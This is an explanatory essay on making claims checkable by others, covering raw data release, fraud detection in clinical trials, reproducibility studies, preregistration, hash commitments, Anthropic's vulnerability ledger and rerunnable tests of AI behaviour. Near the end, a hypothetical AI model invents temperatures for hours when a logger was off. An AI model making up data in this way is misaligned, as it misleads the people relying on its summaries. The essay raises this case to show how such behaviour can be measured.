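The claimant first splits the claim into the parts its conclusion depends on, matches each part to the observation behind it, and releases those observations in the earliest form she can share. She adds the code for her calculations, a data dictionary that explains what each column means, and a list of every edit. Finally, she asks a stranger to reproduce one number from the released material.

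### Splitting the claim

The tenant's complaint about her cold bedroom depends on at least five claims, and her temperature file is direct evidence about only the last of them.

| What has to be true | What the tenant can attach |
|---|---|
| The logger was in the bedroom | Dated photographs of it on the bedside table |
| The logger reads accurately | Its readings from an hour in a sealed bag of melting ice, which should be close to 0 °C |
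| The radiator was on full | Readings from a second logger taped to the radiator |
| The three weeks were ordinary winter weeks | The local weather station's records for those weeks and for past winters |
| The overnight temperature fell below 15 °C | The logger file and her calculation |

She may have no evidence about the radiator except her memory. If so, she should write that this part rests on her word, so that the landlord knows which part to question.

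This step produces a quality that Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a writer who tests the claims in non-fiction books, named "epistemic legibility" in 2022. An argument is legible if a reader can easily identify the claims its conclusion depends on and work out how to check them. A figure for England's income in 1700, with a named method and set of tax records, is easy to test even if it is wrong, whereas "Historically, England was rich" is hard to test.

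Van Nostrand insists that legibility is separate from correctness. She considers Carol Dweck's *Mindset*, a popular book about how beliefs about ability affect learning, very wrong, but credits Dweck with describing the experiments so clearly that critics could object to particular steps. When a vague argument is wrong, a critic first has to guess what the author meant, and many critics give up. Van Nostrand admits that she does too and worries that this penalises people for being clear.

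Precise detail about one part of a claim can also distract from missing evidence about another. Van Nostrand mentions advertisements for alternative medicine that give exact, well-referenced numbers about the brain but are vague about the treatment. A tenant could similarly provide a calibration certificate accurate to two decimal places but no information about the radiator. Listing the parts of the claim before collecting the evidence makes such a gap obvious.

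A record can be legible without showing how much the claimant trusts each part of it. Luke Muehlhauser addresses this in his guide to "reasoning transparency" for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He starts from the reader's question of how far an analysis should change their mind. He mainly recommends opening with a summary linked to the supporting sections, indicating which considerations matter most, and stating how confident the author is in each major claim and on what basis. That basis might be a careful reading of studies the author is competent to judge, a quick skim of studies outside the author's expertise, or a vague impression from conversations.

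His own reports include phrases that rarely appear in journals, such as "Supposedly (I haven't checked)". In a report on insomnia, he wrote that his list of about 70 research reviews was fairly complete. He made this claim testable in a footnote, where he said he was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five reviews of a kind he defined. As a labor-intensive extreme, he describes a report by the charity evaluator GiveWell with 125 endnotes and archived copies of most of its sources. He thinks few other analysts should go that far.

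However, readers have to take a stated confidence on trust, because nobody else can confirm that Muehlhauser was 70% confident. Stating it helps readers see where checking would be most useful, but they still need the underlying record to check.

### Making the file usable by a stranger

The tenant should release the file as it came off the logger. A tidied spreadsheet reflects her decisions about what to change, and the landlord can't check those without the original. Some records do need changes before release. A hospital would have to remove patients' names, and might replace dates of birth with ages. Generally, the release should leave out as little as possible and state what was removed.

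Her code may be just a formula that averages the readings between 11 pm and 6 am, but it is still worth including. Without it, the landlord might start the night at 10 pm, get a different answer and become suspicious.

One line in the data dictionary can keep others from mistaking a missing-value code for a measurement. For example, a temperature logger might store a missing reading as −99. If one of a night's 42 readings is missing and the other 41 average 14.2 °C, someone who doesn't know the code will average all 42 values and get 11.5 °C.

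The list of edits covers whatever she did to the data afterwards. If she left two hours on 9 January out of her calculation because the window was open, she should keep those rows in the file, mark them in an extra column and give the reason. The landlord can then run the calculation with and without them.

Finally, she picks one number the conclusion depends on, such as the average for the coldest night, and asks a friend to reproduce it using only the package. Every question the friend has to ask shows that something is missing from the package. This test might take an hour, but like any re-analysis, it doesn't check whether the readings themselves are accurate.

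### What one editor found in the spreadsheets

Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, came close to measuring how much difference the raw record makes. Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, assessed all 526 randomised controlled trials (studies that allocate patients to treatments by chance) submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient for 153 of the trials, and only the manuscript and its summary figures for the other 373.

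| | Trials | With false data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient-level data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient-level data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

His "false data" is broader than fraud. It includes impossible values and incorrect calculations as well as duplicated rows and figures copied from published work. He called a trial a "zombie" if it had so much false data that he thought discovering it after publication would have led to a retraction.

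The odds of finding false data were 67 to 86 with a spreadsheet and 6 to 367 without one, an odds ratio of about 48. Carlisle's statistical model, which also allowed for submission date and oddities in the summary figures, gave a ratio of 47 (95% credible interval 17 to 144), and even the lower limit would be a very large difference.

Carlisle looked for patterns that are unlikely in data from real patients, because he could seldom tell whether an individual value was true. He coloured the cells of each spreadsheet by value so that repeats stood out, and plotted each column in the order the authors had supplied to look for recurring sequences. He examined the decimals on their own, in case someone had copied a column and changed only the whole-number part of each measurement. He counted how often each final digit appeared, and recalculated the averages and statistical tests in the manuscript.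 To judge whether a repeated pattern could be due to chance, he reshuffled the values by computer and checked how often a similar pattern appeared.

Some of the problems were well hidden. One spreadsheet, from a trial the journal had already published, had 536 rows and 91 columns. He spent more than 24 hours on it and saw the copied blocks only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. In another case he missed repeated sequences until the paper's fourth revision. The authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the numbers.

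Summary figures occasionally reveal false data too. One manuscript reported 32 rates, such as 26 patients out of 100, and the number of patients was even every time. If odd and even numbers are equally likely and the rates are independent, the chance of this is 1 in 2³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion. But a typical manuscript has only a handful of averages to examine, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle also used a statistical test to check whether groups' starting averages were too alike or too different to be due to chance. At the usual threshold, 61 of the 73 trials with false data passed. A journal that asked for patient data only when the averages looked suspicious would therefore miss most of these trials.

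In the landlord's calculation, a closer look at a possibly forged file hardly helped. It can help more with raw data, because each of the thousands of values is a chance for a forger to make a mistake. Carlisle's methods work best against people who copy and paste, though, and someone who generated fake patient data with decent statistical software would leave fewer traces.

### Testing Carlisle's inference

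Access to spreadsheets does not fully explain the odds ratio, because Carlisle did not request them at random. Before March 2019 he mainly requested data from trials that had already aroused suspicion, for example because of the authors' history, copied text or implausible results. Those trials probably contained more false data than average. After that the journal requested data routinely, but only for trials from China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which submitted many papers. So the 44% is not an estimate for medical trials in general.

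Once the requests became routine, the rate of false data fell only from 50% (8 of 16 spreadsheets) to 43% (59 of 137). It should have dropped sharply if prior suspicion explained most of the result.

Comparing all submissions, with or without spreadsheets, is more convincing. As the share of trials with spreadsheets rose from 5% to 65%, the share in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4% (12 of 314) to 29% (61 of 212). This comparison doesn't depend on which trials he picked, as long as submissions were about equally honest in both periods. At the later rate, he would have found false data in about 90 of the first 314 trials instead of 12. Some of the increase may be due to his practice or growing suspicion, but the spreadsheets probably account for most of it.

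His verdicts on the severity of the problems are less secure. His table of countries adds up to 108 spreadsheets from the seven countries and 29 from elsewhere after March 2019. He found false data in similar proportions of the two groups, 44% and 41%, but classed 34 of the 108 as zombies and only one of the 29. The faults in the seven countries' trials may have been worse, or he may have judged similar faults more harshly. He raises the possibility of bias himself, and acknowledges giving less benefit of the doubt to authors who had submitted a zombie before. He thinks the paper's most important problem is that it records his opinion.

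He did make that opinion checkable by giving his reasons for each trial in an online appendix. Readers can also check his counts. His summary lists 73 trials with false data, one sentence in the paper implies 74, and the rows of the table add up to 75. The difference doesn't affect anything important, but nobody could have noticed it if he had published only the percentages.

### Asking before and after publication

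Many researchers don't publish their data but promise to share it on request. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak tested those promises in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*. They requested the data for 1,792 articles whose authors had said they would share it, all published in January 2019 by 333 open-access journals. Only 254 author groups replied, and 122 (6.8% of those who had promised) supplied the data.

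*Data is not available upon request* (Hussey, 2025) describes requests for the data behind 52 articles that used the same psychological test. Hussey received replies for 43 articles, agreements to share for 22, and data for 14. Eighteen of the articles had promised data on request, and he obtained data for three of them. He obtained data for eight of the 31 articles with no statement about data, a slightly higher rate, although the numbers are too small to conclude anything from the difference.

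Many of the reasons were mundane. Researchers had retired, left academia or gone on maternity leave, and others stopped replying. Some said they could share only through a university platform that did not exist yet. Hussey also cites an earlier finding that the odds of a dataset still existing fall by 17% with each year of an article's age. At that rate, the odds after ten years are about a sixth of what they were. This is a good reason to prepare the package at publication, even for a claimant who has nothing to hide and fully intends to help.

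Requests for data succeed much more often when an editor makes them before deciding whether to publish. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) reports on trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*, the same journal as Carlisle's, between June 2023 and February 2024. The journal requested patient-level data and code during peer review and received the data for 59 of 68 trials (87%).

Incentives are the obvious explanation for the gap between 87% and 6.8%, and Bramley suggests it, but the gap doesn't measure their effect alone. Researchers lose nothing by ignoring a stranger's email after publication, and if they answer it, the stranger may find a mistake. If they ignore an editor, they may lose the publication. The two studies also differ in other ways. The researchers Bramley studied had all recently run a clinical trial, so their data were probably close at hand and in better order than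 the average dataset in the other study.

Evidence from journals also suggests that a data-sharing policy needs someone with the power to hold up a paper. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues, 2022) compared 65 trials from before an international data-sharing policy with 65 from after it, and found no association between the policy and sharing. In leading economics and political science journals, by contrast, the share of papers with data and code attached rose from 59% in 2014 to nearly 90% in 2021–2023. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) reports that where a journal appointed a data editor, who enforces the policy and reruns the authors' code before publication, much of the improvement came within a year.

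What Bramley's authors sent was often hard to use. Only five of the 59 datasets came with a full data dictionary, and another 12 with a partial one, although he could work out most of the column names from the context. Authors of 24 of the 68 trials supplied code. Several groups sent documents labelled as code that contained none. Bramley judged that three of the packages were ready to reproduce and that another 29 might be, but he lacked the resources to rerun them. (His own letter comes with code and no data, presumably because the data describe confidential submissions.)

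Before anyone had examined a file, authors responded to the request by reporting errors in their own manuscripts for six of the 68 trials. They might have found the errors anyway, but more likely they rechecked their data because they expected someone else to examine it.

### The dataset that nobody outside could see

On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published an analysis of more than 96,000 hospital patients with Covid-19, about 15,000 of whom had received hydroxychloroquine or a related malaria drug. The analysis indicated that the treatment did not work and might raise the risk of heart arrhythmias and death, according to MedCity News' *Study that raised safety concerns about hydroxychloroquine in Covid-19 retracted* (2020). The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Authors retract Lancet study indicating hydroxychloroquine was linked with higher death rates* reports that the World Health Organization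 paused clinical trials of the drug as a result.

All the patient data came from Surgisphere, a Chicago company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the paper's four authors. More than 100 clinicians and scientists signed an open letter questioning the data and asking for independent validation, as CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study* reports. The other three authors then commissioned outside reviewers to establish where the database came from, confirm that it was complete and repeat the analysis.

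Surgisphere refused to give the reviewers the full dataset or its client contracts. Two weeks after publication, the three authors withdrew the paper in Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020), *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, writing that they could "no longer vouch" for the data. Carlisle calls this statement illogical because all but one of them had been unable to access the data. The *New England Journal of Medicine* also retracted a paper based on the company's data.

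The paper had the credentials of its authors and of one of the world's most prominent medical journals, but the peer reviewers had only a manuscript and its summary tables to check. Carlisle found false data in only 2% of the trials he assessed with that kind of information, so it isn't surprising that the reviewers let the paper through. Showing them the contracts would not have breached patients' privacy, and a confidential audit would have been far less intrusive than publishing the patients' records.

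Part of the paper's conclusion may have been right. *COVID-19 therapeutics* recounts that on the day of the retraction, the investigators of RECOVERY, a clinical trial that tested hydroxychloroquine among other treatments, announced that the drug had not reduced deaths among hospital patients. The same article notes that a day earlier, the monitoring committee of the World Health Organization's own trial had reviewed its mortality data and found no reason to change the protocol. Both trials had patient records that someone could go back to. RECOVERY's result supports the claim that the drug did not work, but it is no reason to trust Surgisphere's database.

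### How often the numbers come out the same

A stranger should be able to reproduce a published result from the shared data and code. The largest recent test of this is the SCORE programme, in which 865 researchers examined work in the social and behavioural sciences. They looked for the data behind 600 papers from 2009 to 2018 and found it for 24% (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). Only 20% had both data and code (WesternU, *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*). Independent analysts then tried to repeat the calculations in 143 papers.

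| What the analysts had | Same result exactly | Same result at least approximately |
|---|---|---|
| The original data and code | 77% | 91% |
| Public sources from which to rebuild the dataset | 11% | 38% |
| All 143 papers | 54% | 74% |

Analysts who had to rebuild the dataset might, for example, download the census and follow the paper's description of how the authors processed it. If they fail, that doesn't prove the authors made a mistake. The description may leave out small decisions, such as which households to exclude, so the analysts have to guess. Code records those decisions even if the authors didn't think them worth mentioning. Authors who share their code may also be more careful, so sharing probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

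About one paper in eleven failed to give roughly the same result even with the original data and code. Abel Brodeur, a University of Ottawa economist who has seen similar failures in his own project, told The New York Times (2026) that "sometimes the coding errors are crazy".

The Institute for Replication re-analysed 110 papers published in 2022 and 2023 in economics and political science journals that require authors to publish data and code. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* reports that the teams reproduced 85% of the published results. They fixed trivial faults, such as broken file paths and missing software, without counting them as failures. In the remaining 15%, data or code was incomplete, or the code did not run or gave inconsistent results. The researchers warn that 85% may be an upper bound, because the sample was not random and they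 chose journals that enforce their rules.

Most of these checks also started from cleaned data rather than the raw record. Nearly all the packages contained cleaned data and the code that turned it into results, but only about 30% included the raw data and the code for cleaning it. If an author had dropped the wrong rows while cleaning, a team could have reproduced every number in the paper exactly without noticing the mistake.

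Reproducing a number also doesn't show that the author's choices were the only sensible ones. The Institute's teams varied those choices within reason, for example by leaving out outliers or measuring the outcome differently. Of the results that were originally statistically significant, 72% stayed significant and in the same direction. In SCORE, for each of 100 papers, at least five analysts independently used the same data to answer the same question. Of their analyses, 34% came within a narrow margin of the published result, although 74% reached the same conclusion.

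Shared data made all of these tests possible, but the outcome depended partly on who ran them. The Institute's more experienced programmers found fewer results that held up, so the 72% would probably have been lower if equally skilled teams had examined every paper.

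## Showing that nothing was left out

The teams that re-analysed published papers could work only with the data the authors had released. If an author had run several studies and written up only the one that worked, a team could have reproduced every number in the paper without learning that the other studies existed.

A tenant can mislead her landlord in the same way with genuine readings. Suppose she runs her logger from November to March and sends him only the three coldest weeks. The photographs and the ice test check out, and he gets the same averages as she does. He would notice if she had cut mild nights out of the middle, because the logger takes a reading every ten minutes and the file would have gaps. But he can't tell from the file that she started recording before the first row or continued after the last. The weather station's records may show that those weeks were unusually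 cold, but many claims have no such outside record.

### Twenty tests of a useless additive

Suppose a company sells a radiator additive that does nothing. It tests the additive in twenty buildings, comparing treated rooms with untreated ones. It calls a test a success if chance alone would produce a difference that large no more than 5% of the time. Each test has a 95% chance of failing, so the chance that all twenty fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If one succeeds, the company publishes only that test, in full, with the raw record, the code and a data dictionary.

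How much weight the landlord should give this depends on a number missing from the release. Suppose an additive that works would succeed in 80% of tests, he initially gives this one a 10% chance of working, and he knows the company publishes any successful test.

| Tests the company ran | Chance of at least one success if the additive is useless | Likelihood ratio of at least one success | Probability that the additive works |
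|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16 | 64% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 | 33% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 60 | 95% | 1.05 | 10% |

He could receive the same files in all four cases. These figures apply to a landlord who knows how many tests were run but not how the others turned out. If he learned that the other nineteen had failed, he should drop the claim altogether, because an additive that works 80% of the time would almost never fail nineteen times out of twenty.

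The 64% figure is correct only if the tests are independent. If the company had analysed one building's data in twenty ways, the results would tend to agree, and the chance of a false success would be below 64% but probably still well above 5%.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Twenty companies could each test a useless additive once, and the one that got a positive result by chance could publish it in good faith while the others moved on without publishing.

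### Stating the number of attempts

The simplest remedy is for claimants to say how many tests they ran, including the ones that failed. A reader who knows there were twenty tests can also demand a stricter threshold. Dividing 5% by twenty gives 0.25% per test, which brings the chance of any false success back to about 5%.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, gave the count in a case where leaving it out would have sounded more impressive. They work at Anthropic and had used the company's new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for security flaws in software. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The run that found it cost less than $50. But they had made a thousand runs, at a total cost of just under $20,000, and they point out that the smaller figure makes sense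 only in hindsight. (The thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings, so $20,000 is not quite the price of one flaw either.)

The trouble with a stated count is that readers have to take it on trust. Even an honest claimant may not know what to include. The additive company might forget a pilot test that it abandoned after two days, or not think of it as a test at all. (What to infer when a claimant refuses to give a number is a separate matter.)

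### Publishing the plan first

A claimant can also commit to its choices in advance by preregistering a study, which means publishing the plan before the data exist, usually in a public registry that dates the plan and keeps it. The additive company would state how many buildings it will test, which temperatures it will compare, how it will do the calculation and what will count as success. If it registers all twenty tests, anyone can look up the nineteen it never reported. Preregistration also helps when twenty different companies run one test each, provided they all register.

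A registered plan is useful only if it is specific. Suppose a medical team registers "pain after surgery" as its outcome. The team could measure pain at 1, 6, 12 or 24 hours, either at rest or during movement. It could then report the average score or the share of patients in severe pain, and include or exclude patients who dropped out. These choices allow 32 different analyses, all consistent with the registration.

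*Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) compared manuscripts with registry entries for 209 of the trials whose data Carlisle had examined at *Anaesthesia*.

| | Trials (of 209) |
|---|---|
| Preregistered | 195 (93%) |
| Primary outcome matched the registration | 166 (79%) |
| Secondary outcomes matched the registration | 100 (48%) |
| Analysis matched the registration | 11 (5%) |

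Only one trial clearly departed from its registered analysis of the primary outcome, the measure a trial is mainly designed to test. For the remaining 197, there was too little detail about the analysis to make a comparison, so the researchers could have chosen it after seeing the data without contradicting anything they had registered.

The results suggest that some authors may have left findings out. A *p* value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment has no effect, and results below 0.05 are usually called significant. Bramley and colleagues found that *p* values just above 0.05 were much rarer than values just below it, with a sudden step instead of a gradual decline. One explanation is *p*-hacking, or running several analyses and reporting only the significant ones. The journal's own preference for significant results can't have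 caused the step directly, because these were manuscripts as submitted. But authors may also have chosen not to submit trials with disappointing results, and the step doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Preregistration did not help identify trials with invented data. Of the 35 trials with problems bad enough to justify retraction, 33 were preregistered, about the same proportion as among the other trials. Someone who invents patients can easily make them fit the registered plan.

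The date on a plan proves only that the plan existed by then. A hospital would find it hard to run a trial in secret before registering it, since patients and staff would know. But if a test takes five minutes on a laptop, the claimant can run it first, register a plan that matches the result, and run it again. For such tests, the plan should depend on something the claimant doesn't have yet, such as next winter's temperatures or data that the checker will supply.

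### Committing to a plan without revealing it

Sometimes a claimant can't publish the plan without spoiling it. Suppose the tenant suspects that her landlord turns up the building's boiler whenever he knows she is recording. She wants to keep her three weeks secret but be able to prove later that she chose them in advance.

She can do this with a commitment, a value she publishes now so that others can check the document against it when she reveals it later. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Kalzumeus' *Dropping hashes*, a guide for non-specialists, gives the hashes of the sentence "This is what a hash looks like." and of the same sentence without its full stop. The two 128-character strings look completely unrelated.

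The tenant would proceed as follows.

1. She writes the document: "I will record from 12 January to 1 February."
2. She has her computer generate a long random string, say 32 bytes, and adds it to the end.
3. She computes the hash of the whole thing with a standard method such as SHA-512.
4. She publishes the hash, and the name of the method, somewhere that records the date and that she can't edit afterwards. An email to the landlord would do.
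5. In February she gives him the document and the random string. He computes the hash himself and compares it with the one in his inbox.

If the hashes match, she hasn't changed the dates. To cheat, she would need two documents with different dates and the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to produce such a pair for a modern hash function.

The random string keeps the dates secret in the meantime. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the document, but anyone can guess a document, hash it and see whether it matches. A three-week recording could start on only about 130 days between November and March, so without the string, a landlord who guessed her wording could try every date in well under a second. The string forces him to guess 32 random bytes as well, and these have 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many for any computer to search.

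The string should also have a fixed length, or the tenant could argue afterwards about where the document ended and the string began. The software library MetamorphicLog combines the committed value with a string of exactly 32 bytes, and a checker needs both to verify the commitment. The tenant must also keep the string safe, because she can't open the commitment without it.

*Hashmarks*, a proposal for testing what AI systems know about dangerous subjects, deliberately leaves guessing possible. Experts write questions and publish a hash of each correct answer combined with its question rather than with a secret string. Anyone who already knows an answer can confirm it, but the hash doesn't reveal the answer to anyone else. The experts use a slow hashing method so that trying many guesses takes a long time.

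Security researchers use commitments to claim credit for finding flaws that are too dangerous to publish yet. In Kalzumeus's example, a researcher who finds a way to break into Google writes it up, posts only the report's hash in a public forum and tells Google privately. After Google has fixed the flaw, the researcher publishes the report, and everyone can see that it existed before the fix. Commitments are also part of zero-knowledge proofs, which let a claimant prove something about a document without revealing it.

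### Galileo's anagram

Scientists did something similar with anagrams long before computers. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters *ceiiinosssttuv*. Two years later he revealed that they stood for his law of springs, *ut tensio, sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force".

Galileo had done the same in 1610 with a jumble of 37 letters about a discovery from his telescope. Johannes Kepler tried to unscramble it and got a Latin sentence hailing the twin children of Mars, which he took to mean that Mars had two moons. Galileo's solution was *altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi*, "I have observed the highest planet to be triple", referring to Saturn.

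Both sentences use the same letters, if *u* and *v* count as one letter, as they did for Latin printers. So Galileo's anagram didn't commit him to anything about Saturn. If somebody had discovered two moons of Mars the following month, Galileo could have adopted Kepler's solution and claimed priority, which a modern hash would prevent.

But no hash would have helped with the other problem, which is that Galileo was wrong about Saturn being triple. His telescope was too weak to resolve the rings, and he took them for two companions, one on each side of the planet. He could prove that he had made the claim in 1610, but the claim was an honest mistake. In the same way, a matching hash shows that a file has not changed since a certain date, but the file could still be mistaken or invented. An early hash does force a forger to invent her readings before she knows what the checker's own logger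 will record.

### Committing to many and revealing one

A commitment also doesn't show how many others the claimant made. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. A forecaster could publish a hash of each set under a different name and later reveal only the correct one, which would pass every step of the check. This is the same trick the additive company used with its tests.

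One solution is for both sides to agree beforehand on a single place for commitments, so that anyone can count them, and for the claimant to reveal every one by a certain date. If the claimant can't reveal everything, somebody else should choose what to reveal. In NoCherry, a specification for a service of this kind, the claimant first commits to a set of results. Randomness that an outside source publishes only afterwards then determines which ones to reveal. Suppose a company commits to 100 test results, 20 of them embarrassing, and has to reveal ten at random. The chance that none of the 20 is among them is about 10%. This works only for results in the set, and the company could have left out the embarrassing ones before it committed.

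### Logs that reveal deletions

A chained log makes it harder to remove results later. Each entry after the first contains the hash of the previous entry. The tenant's first entry might be her readings for week one, and her second would be her readings for week two plus the hash of the first. Each entry's hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.

Suppose she emails the landlord the hash of entry ten and later deletes the mild readings from week four. Entry five now contains a hash that matches no remaining entry. She can quickly repair the chain by recalculating every entry from there on, but the last hash will then differ from the one she emailed. The landlord therefore needs to keep only that one hash to detect a change to any of the ten weeks of readings.

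The chain protects nothing until she has sent that line, because she can rebuild it as often as she likes. Even then, she can drop any weeks after the last hash she sent. She could also keep two chains, one for the landlord and one for a tribunal, unless both look for the hash in the same public place. In the 1990s a company called Surety began printing a hash of its customers' records in the classified notices of *The New York Times* every week, since nobody can recall and alter every copy of a newspaper.

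A larger problem is that a chained log can't reveal something that nobody wrote in it. The additive company could keep its failures out of the log. This is harder if entries follow a fixed schedule, so that a missing one is noticeable, or if the measuring instrument writes them automatically. It helps even more if an outsider knows how many attempts there were. If the company had hired a laboratory that charged per test, the twenty invoices would show that nineteen results were missing.

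### The flaws that Mythos Preview found

Anthropic's search for security flaws is a large current example of commitments in use. When Carlini and colleagues published their post on 7 April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed. Describing these flaws would have helped attackers, but without descriptions readers had little to check.

Anthropic published hashes of fifteen documents in an appendix to the post. It said the documents described flaws in, or contained working attacks on, web browsers, the Linux kernel, a smartphone lock screen and other targets. In a footnote, it acknowledged that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". The company promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever was responsible for the software. As of mid-July it had replaced none of them, which was within the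 deadline for any flaw reported after early March.

In May Anthropic also opened a public ledger of commitments. By 2 November it contained 7,349 hashes, each for a finding that Anthropic (2026) had reported or planned to report. When a finding's secrecy period ends, the company publishes the underlying file, which includes the project's name, a description of the flaw and steps to reproduce it. Anyone can then download the file, compute its hash and compare that with the ledger entry, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. The file's listed fields don't include a random string, but an outsider would have to guess several paragraphs of exact wording, so the contents should still be hard to work out from the hash.

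The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than its hashes. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. To get a date that doesn't depend on the company, a checker needs a copy of the ledger that somebody else saved. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) told a public mailing list on 23 May that the ledger had up to 1,611 entries. His message establishes that a list of about that length existed by then, but he didn't copy the hashes, so it can't date any particular entry. Each version of the ledger also comes with a checksum, a single hash of all its data. Anyone who records the checksum can later tell whether a supposed copy of that version is genuine.

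Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, even when it withdraws a finding, so outsiders can count the withdrawals. Garrity (2026), who writes for the security company VulnCheck, did this in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. He counted 2,736 entries, of which 202 were fixed and 247 were withdrawn or duplicates, and took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that over 91% of the findings it had sent for review were real. The inference is shaky, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a new hash, and it counts duplicates of real flaws as real. But an entry withdrawn before its details are revealed shows only a hash and a date, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic withdrew it to correct a typing error or because it was a false alarm.

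The ledger is also not a complete list of what the models found. In November Anthropic reported 37,966 candidate flaws, about five times the number of entries. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings, so the same rate may not hold for the thousands that nobody has reviewed. Because Anthropic gave the total as well as the number reviewed, readers can see that the 94.2% applies to only about a sixth of the candidates.

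Outsiders can also test whether a list is complete by looking for an item that should be on it. In June, Garrity looked for a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had described in its April post, and reported in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) that it was missing. Anthropic had little reason to hide a flaw it had already publicised, and the November version of the list includes it, but the omission showed that the June list was incomplete.

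Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained in June that Anthropic was withholding the details and saying "trust us". It is hard to see what else the company could responsibly have done about unfixed flaws. A hash only lets readers check the details later. By November the company could point to more than ninety public records of flaws in software such as OpenSSL, Wireshark and the Linux kernel. When the software's maintainers have confirmed and fixed a flaw, readers have evidence that it was real, which a hash can't give them.

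The maintainers also disagreed with Anthropic about how serious the flaws were. Each committed file contains Claude's severity rating for the flaw, so the company can't quietly lower it after the reveal. In September Garrity compared the ratings for findings that both sides had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them critical or high, and the maintainers only 51.3%. The security firms that Anthropic engaged were much closer to Claude. By November they had reviewed 1,868 of the findings in the ledger and given 88% of them exactly the same rating. Anthropic says that maintainers often apply rules specific to their own project. That may account for much of the difference, but the maintainers' ratings are probably a better guide to how serious the flaws are, because the maintainers have to fix them.

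## Claims about AI behaviour that others can rerun

A software flaw usually appears every time someone follows the steps to reproduce it, so a maintainer can often confirm a report with one attempt. But an AI model may do something in one run and not in the next, even with identical instructions. For others to check a claim about a model's behaviour, whoever makes it has to report how often the behaviour occurred and exactly how to repeat the test.

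Suppose the landlord pastes tenants' logger files into an AI model and asks for a summary. The tenant complains that the model makes up temperatures for hours when the logger was off. He tries it once, gets an accurate summary and concludes that she is wrong. She would do better to write, "The 2 November version of this model, with default settings, these instructions and no tools, gave a temperature for a missing hour in 12 of 200 runs." In general, a claim others can rerun says that a named version, under stated conditions, did X in *k* of *n* runs, judged by a stated rule.

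| What she releases | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The model's name and version, and the date of the runs | He tests a later version that behaves differently |
| The system instructions, which the operator places before the user's message | He doesn't know that they told the model to leave no gaps in its tables |
| The sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the output | He uses a setting that makes the behaviour rarer |
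| The harness, the software that feeds the model its tasks, tools and memory and collects its answers | His software cuts long files short and hers doesn't |
| The full transcript of every run, with all instructions, inputs, outputs and tool actions | He can't recount the 12 cases or look for ones she missed |
| The grading rule | She counts "probably about 14 °C" as an invented reading and he doesn't |

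"Every run" includes the 188 in which nothing went wrong, for the same reason that the additive company should report its failed tests. If she used another AI model to grade the summaries, she should also release that model's instructions and grades, so that he can grade a sample by hand and compare his grades with the model's.

### The LaMDA conversation

A screenshot of one invented temperature would be much weaker evidence. It could show the only failure in a thousand attempts. It also leaves out the earlier part of the conversation, where she might have told the model to fill every gap with a plausible number. And anyone can change the text of a web page before taking the screenshot.

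In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published *Is LaMDA Sentient? — an Interview* as evidence that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google had not yet opened LaMDA to the public. Lemoine and a collaborator had joined several chat sessions into one conversation. They said they had edited some of their own prompts for readability and marked those prompts, but had not changed any of LaMDA's replies.

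The transcript marks the prompts that were edited, but the prompts matter as much as the replies, because a language model produces its output by continuing the text it receives. In one of the marked prompts, Lemoine tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. LaMDA emphatically agrees. Readers couldn't see what Lemoine had originally typed or put the question to LaMDA themselves.

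The original logs would have shown exactly what Blake Lemoine asked LaMDA. Repeating his question would have been more informative, a hundred times in his wording, which assumed that LaMDA would like people to know it is sentient, and a hundred times with the assumption that it would like people to know it is not. If the model had agreed about equally often both times, its agreement would have been very weak evidence. Neither the logs nor the repeated questions could have established whether LaMDA was sentient, since there was no agreed test for sentience, but outsiders could at least have checked what it tended to output.

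### Twelve cases in 200 runs

The tenant's 12 cases in 200 runs give a rate of 6%, but another 200 runs would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. One common method, Wilson's, uses the observed rate *p*, the number of runs *n*, and *z* = 1.96:

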